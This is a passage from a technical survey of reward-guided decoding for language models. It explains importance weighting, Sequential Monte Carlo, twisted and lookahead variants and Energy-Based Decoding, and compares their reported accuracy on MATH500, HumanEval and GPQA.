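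SyRuP uses the same weights at every token, but their effect depends on how far the base model's top token leads. A small bonus for another candidate won't overturn a lead of 5 logits, but it can easily overturn a lead of 0.1. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, 9.8% of the chosen tokens were not the top choice under the base model, the reward or the contrastive signal alone. On average, the base model ranked these tokens between second and third, so the combined score mostly selected close alternatives to the base model's top choice.

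*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) provides a more direct test, although it steers away from a weaker reference model instead of using a reward model. It applies full strength only when the base model's two most likely tokens have similar probabilities, and little or none when one is clearly more likely. With this method, accuracy still improved at maximum strengths of 0.5 to 1, where a fixed strength steered too far. A fixed strength worked best near 0.5 for scoring multiple-choice answers, but had to stay between 0.2 and 0.3 for generating text, because early changes compound over the rest of the response.

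Uncertainty is an imperfect measure of a token's importance, since the base model may give two synonyms similar probabilities or give a wrong token high probability at a crucial step. Uncertainty could still help save computation. Kim and colleagues suggest running SyRuP's second pass only at uncertain tokens, which would avoid much of the doubling in time, but they have not tested this.

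## Sequential Monte Carlo: correcting the next-token rule with several samples

TARo and SyRuP change how strongly the reward acts, but they still generate one response from left to right, using a next-token rule that omits the lookahead term. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) generates several responses in parallel and uses weights to decide which to continue. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed SMC as an alternative to standard decoding. With enough samples, SMC recovers the response-level optimum even if the token-level rewards don't account for future tokens.

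### Importance weights

Suppose we can sample from one distribution, the *proposal*, but want samples from another, the *target*. The *importance weight* of a sample is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. If we draw N samples and pick one with probability proportional to its weight, the result approximately follows the target. Any constant factor shared by all the weights cancels, so we don't need Z(x).

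When the next-token rule is the proposal and the response-level optimum is the target, the weight is the product of the rule's normalisers:

weight(y) = π_base(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / π_rule(y|x) = C(s₁) · C(s₂) · … · C(s_T)

In the two-step example with tokens a and b, a response that starts with a has weight 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, and one that starts with b has weight 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rule starts with a 60% of the time, so the weighted shares are 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.100. Dividing by their sum, 0.154, gives 35% for a and 65% for b, the same as in the optimum. This sum is Z(x), so the average weight also estimates Z(x).

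The base model can also be the proposal. Each response then has weight exp(r(x, y)/β), and sampling a response in proportion to its weight is a softer form of best-of-N, which approaches ordinary best-of-N as β goes to zero.

The correction is exact only in the limit of many samples. The table shows how often the selected response starts with *a* in the two-step example.

| Samples drawn from the rule | Selected response starts with a |
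|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 16 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 35% |

With two samples, both start with a 36% of the time, and no weighting can then select a response that starts with b.

Longer responses need many more samples. A common measure of how many samples still contribute is the *effective sample size*, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). It equals N when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. In the two-step example, 100 samples have an effective size of about 79. For a response made of ten such pairs of tokens, it would be about 10, and for twenty pairs, about 1.

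### Resampling partial responses

Weighting only finished responses wastes computation, because the sampler completes every response that went wrong early. SMC instead weights the partial responses as they grow. It needs a score ψ(s) for each prefix, and works as follows:

1. Start with N copies of the prompt, all with weight 1.
2. Extend each partial response by one token v drawn from the proposal q.
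3. Multiply its weight by [π_base(v|s) / q(v|s)] · [ψ(sv) / ψ(s)].
4. If the effective sample size is below a threshold, draw N partial responses with replacement, with probability proportional to their weights, and reset the weights to 1. Promising responses may be copied several times, while others disappear.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every response is complete, then pick one with probability proportional to its weight.

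The score of a complete response must be exp(r(x, y)/β), but the scores of partial responses can be wrong without changing the distribution that the method approaches as N grows. Bad scores only increase the number of samples needed to approximate that distribution well.

If ψ is the exponential of the rewards so far divided by β, and the next-token rule is the proposal, the factor in step 3 is C(s). The sampler can compute C(s) before choosing the next token, so in the two-step example it can discard some of the prefixes that start with a before sampling their second token.

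Resampling also makes the finished responses less varied, because copies of the same prefix share their history. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) notes that samplers therefore usually resample only when necessary.

### How many samples are enough

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for SMC with the base model as the proposal. The total variation distance between its output and the target is at most

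√(H² · A · (1 + D) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, A is the largest factor by which the optimum raises any next-step probability above the base model's, and D measures the error in the prefix scores. Halving the bound requires four times as many samples. Even with perfect scores (D = 0), A = 2 and only 6 steps, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 requires 7,200 samples. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it is a poor guide to what 16 or 32 samples achieve in practice.

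Golowich and colleagues show that even with perfect scores, plain SMC needs on the order of √H samples when the base model proposes the tokens, while a sampler that uses the same scores to choose its tokens needs only one. Their modified version of SMC avoids this problem by accepting each proposed step with a probability based on the change in score.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the error in a prefix's score by how far it is from the base model's average of the scores one step later. If this error is at most on the order of 1/T for a response of T steps, the computation SMC needs grows polynomially with T instead of exponentially. The threshold makes sense because errors multiply, and an error of 1/T at each of T steps changes the product by a factor of at most about e. They also prove that a single guided response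 without correction can't get arbitrarily close to the target unless the scores are perfect.

### Learning the future factor

*Twisted SMC* scores each prefix with a learned estimate of future reward. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call these scores *twists*. The ideal twist is exp(V(s)/β), where V is the soft value. If the sampler also uses the ideal twists to choose tokens, all the weights stay equal and resampling is unnecessary.

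A contrastive method trains the twists by raising them on prefixes of responses that represent the target and lowering them on prefixes that the current twists favour. To find responses that represent the target, the method generates a batch and weights each response by its actual final reward.

The experiments used very small models. One tested finding rare bad outputs by having a 33-million-parameter story model produce stories that a classifier was more than 99% sure were toxic. Finding such a story by sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. SMC with learned twists and the base model as the proposal came close to the target distribution given enough samples. Using the twists to choose the tokens as well needed orders of magnitude fewer samples. Resampling then made no visible difference, so the improvement came from better token-level scores.

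Because SMC estimates Z(x), it can also measure how far any sampler is from the optimum. Zhao and colleagues did this for single responses drawn with the twists, without resampling. On a similar toxicity task, the KL divergence from the target was 1.11 with contrastive training, 0.98 with PPO and 3.24 with FUDGE's training loss. For writing one-star reviews with GPT-2 Medium, the divergence was 0.55 with contrastive training and 1.04 with PPO. PPO did better on a third task, filling in missing text.

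### Estimating the future with trial continuations

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues avoid training twists by estimating the lookahead term L during generation, from a few trial continuations by the base model.

The two-step example shows what L contributes. Suppose the base model proposes the first token, so half of the partial responses start with a and half with b. The prefix-only weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and resampling by these weights moves the split to 60% and 40%, further from the optimum. The lookahead weights are 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108 and 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.200, which give the correct 35% and 65%. The prefix-only version can still correct the split after the second token, but by then resampling has discarded some of the needed responses that start with b.

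Trial continuations at every step would be expensive, so the published algorithm uses them selectively. It works in blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and science questions and 64 tokens for code:

1. Each of 16 partial responses adds a block, sampled from the base model at a temperature of one quarter.
2. The algorithm multiplies each weight by the block's reward, without any lookahead, and resamples if the effective sample size is too low.
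3. For each duplicate with a low reward, it proposes a replacement for the latest block. It estimates L for both versions from two trial continuations each, then decides which to keep. It does this twice.

The decision in step 3 uses the *Metropolis-Hastings* rule. The sampler accepts the new version if its importance weight is at least as high as the old one's. Otherwise, it accepts with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old. In the two-step example with whole responses proposed by the base model, aa has weight 0.06 and ba has weight 0.20. The sampler always accepts a move from aa to ba, and accepts the reverse move 30% of the time. If repeated indefinitely, these moves sample from the target. They also restore some of the variety that resampling removes.

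The algorithm departs from this theory in two ways. First, the weights in step 2 target the base model sharpened token by token, while the moves in step 3 target its sharpened distribution over whole responses. Second, the moves apply only to low-reward duplicates. A response can leave the low-reward group but can't return to it, so the output favours high rewards more than either target does. This may help accuracy, but the method no longer samples exactly from a known distribution, even with unlimited samples.

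### Results on three 7B models

The table gives accuracy in percent. HumanEval consists of short Python programming problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here to fine-tune the model on mathematics.

| Base model | Test | Unsteered | Best-of-N | SMC, prefix-only | SMC with lookahead | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
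| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 60.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 28.2 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 34.3 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 36.2 | 42.0 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | HumanEval | 41.5 | 43.3 | 62.8 | 78.1 | 52.4 |
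| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GPQA | 33.3 | 33.8 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 33.3 |

Both SMC versions used the same rewards and 16 samples, so the difference between their results comes from the lookahead and the Metropolis-Hastings moves together. This difference is largest on code. Part of the gain over the unsteered model comes from the lower sampling temperature, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 49.8% to 62.8% without using the reward.

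The best-of-N column is a weak baseline because it ranked responses by the base model's log probability rather than by the reward. On HumanEval, the SMC reward came partly from running unit tests. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, a reliable test would find a correct solution among 16 independent attempts 81% of the time. Best-of-N with the same reward could therefore have scored much higher.

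Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also compared the methods by the number of tokens generated, using 82 HumanEval problems, Qwen2.5-7B and between 2 and 128 samples. Best-of-N and prefix-only SMC both stopped improving after 16 samples, at 73%. The full method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. Generating more text therefore doesn't by itself explain the full method's lead, but best-of-N again didn't use the reward. The plateau for prefix-only SMC is puzzling if both versions of SMC sample from the same target, because their accuracies should converge as the number of samples grows. The departures from the theory may explain part of the gap.

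Golowich and colleagues compared SMC with best-of-N, running each 100 times on every MATH500 problem with 32 samples per run. SMC was more accurate on most problems, which extends the finding in *Rollout Roulette* (2025) that SMC does better on average. But prefix scores that matched the target more closely did not lead to higher accuracy, and often went with lower accuracy. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, however, attributes its gains on tasks such as writing database queries to sampling closer to the target. The results probably differ because explicit constraints can make a good target easy to define, whereas in mathematics, sampling closer to the target does not make an answer more likely to be right if the reward is unreliable.

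### Energy-Based Decoding: revising complete responses

Energy-Based Decoding, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, aims at the same KL-penalised optimum but never scores an unfinished response. It keeps one complete response and revises it:

1. Generate four responses and start from the one with the highest reward.
2. Choose one of the boundaries between 12 blocks of the current response. Keep the text before it and let the base model write a new ending.
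3. Accept the new response with probability min(1, exp((new reward − old reward)/β)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 12 attempts.

Step 3 is the Metropolis-Hastings rule again. The base model's probability appears in both the target and the proposal, so it cancels, and the acceptance probability depends only on the rewards. An ordinary reward model is enough, so this method avoids the arbitrary prefix scores that affected ARGS.

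The cancellation requires the reverse move to be equally likely to choose the same cut, but the block boundaries depend on the length of the current response. A 120-token response has a boundary after token 10, while a 132-token replacement has one after token 11, so the reverse move may not exist. Twelve attempts are also too few to guarantee that the starting point no longer matters. The method therefore only approximates the optimum.

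The strength of the steering also varies between prompts. The method divides each reward by the standard deviation of the four initial rewards and sets β to 1/3.5, or about 0.29. A lead of one standard deviation therefore multiplies a response's odds by 33, whether the standard deviation for that prompt is 0.1 or 1. Some of this variation is accidental, because a standard deviation estimated from four responses is noisy.

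The table compares the method with *Power Sampling*, which sharpens the base model's distribution over responses and uses no reward. Both base models have only been pre-trained. The times are averages over the first three tests.

| Base model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsteered | 55.8 | 41.5 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 10 |
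| Qwen2.5-7B | Power Sampling | 66.4 | 57.3 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 343 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Energy-Based Decoding | 72.0 | 62.2 | 32.8 | 21.0 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Unsteered | 69.0 | 59.8 | 34.3 | 8.8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Power Sampling | 79.2 | 66.5 | 40.9 | 29.2 | 477 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Energy-Based Decoding | 79.2 | 68.9 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 128 |

The reward helped most on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, where a pre-trained model often continues the prompt instead of answering it. With Qwen3-8B-Base, Energy-Based Decoding was no better than Power Sampling on MATH500 and only slightly better on the other two objective tests, but it took about a quarter of the time. A larger reward model didn't reliably help. With Qwen2.5-7B, reward models with 0.6B and 8B parameters gave almost the same accuracy on MATH500, and the 0.6B model did better on HumanEval.

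The method took about 10 times as long as unsteered generation on the objective tests and about 20 times as long on open-ended ones. This roughly matches the amount of text it generates, since the four initial responses and 12 new endings, which average about half a response each, come to about ten full responses. The natural baseline is therefore best-of-10 with the same reward model, but Wang and colleagues do not report comparing the method with best-of-N at equal compute. Their tuning results suggest that best-of-N could be competitive. Starting from the best of 25 responses gave a validation accuracy of 81.4%, while the best settings for β and the number of revisions gave 79.2%.

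On Qwen2.5-7B, SMC with lookahead has higher reported scores than Energy-Based Decoding on all three objective tests, including 87.8% against 62.2% on HumanEval. The two experiments used different rewards, and their unsteered scores for the same model differ by up to 9 points. Unit tests also give much more reliable feedback on code than a general reward model does, so the gap doesn't show which sampler is better. SMC has a speed advantage because it can extend its samples in parallel, whereas Energy-Based Decoding must finish each revision before starting the next.
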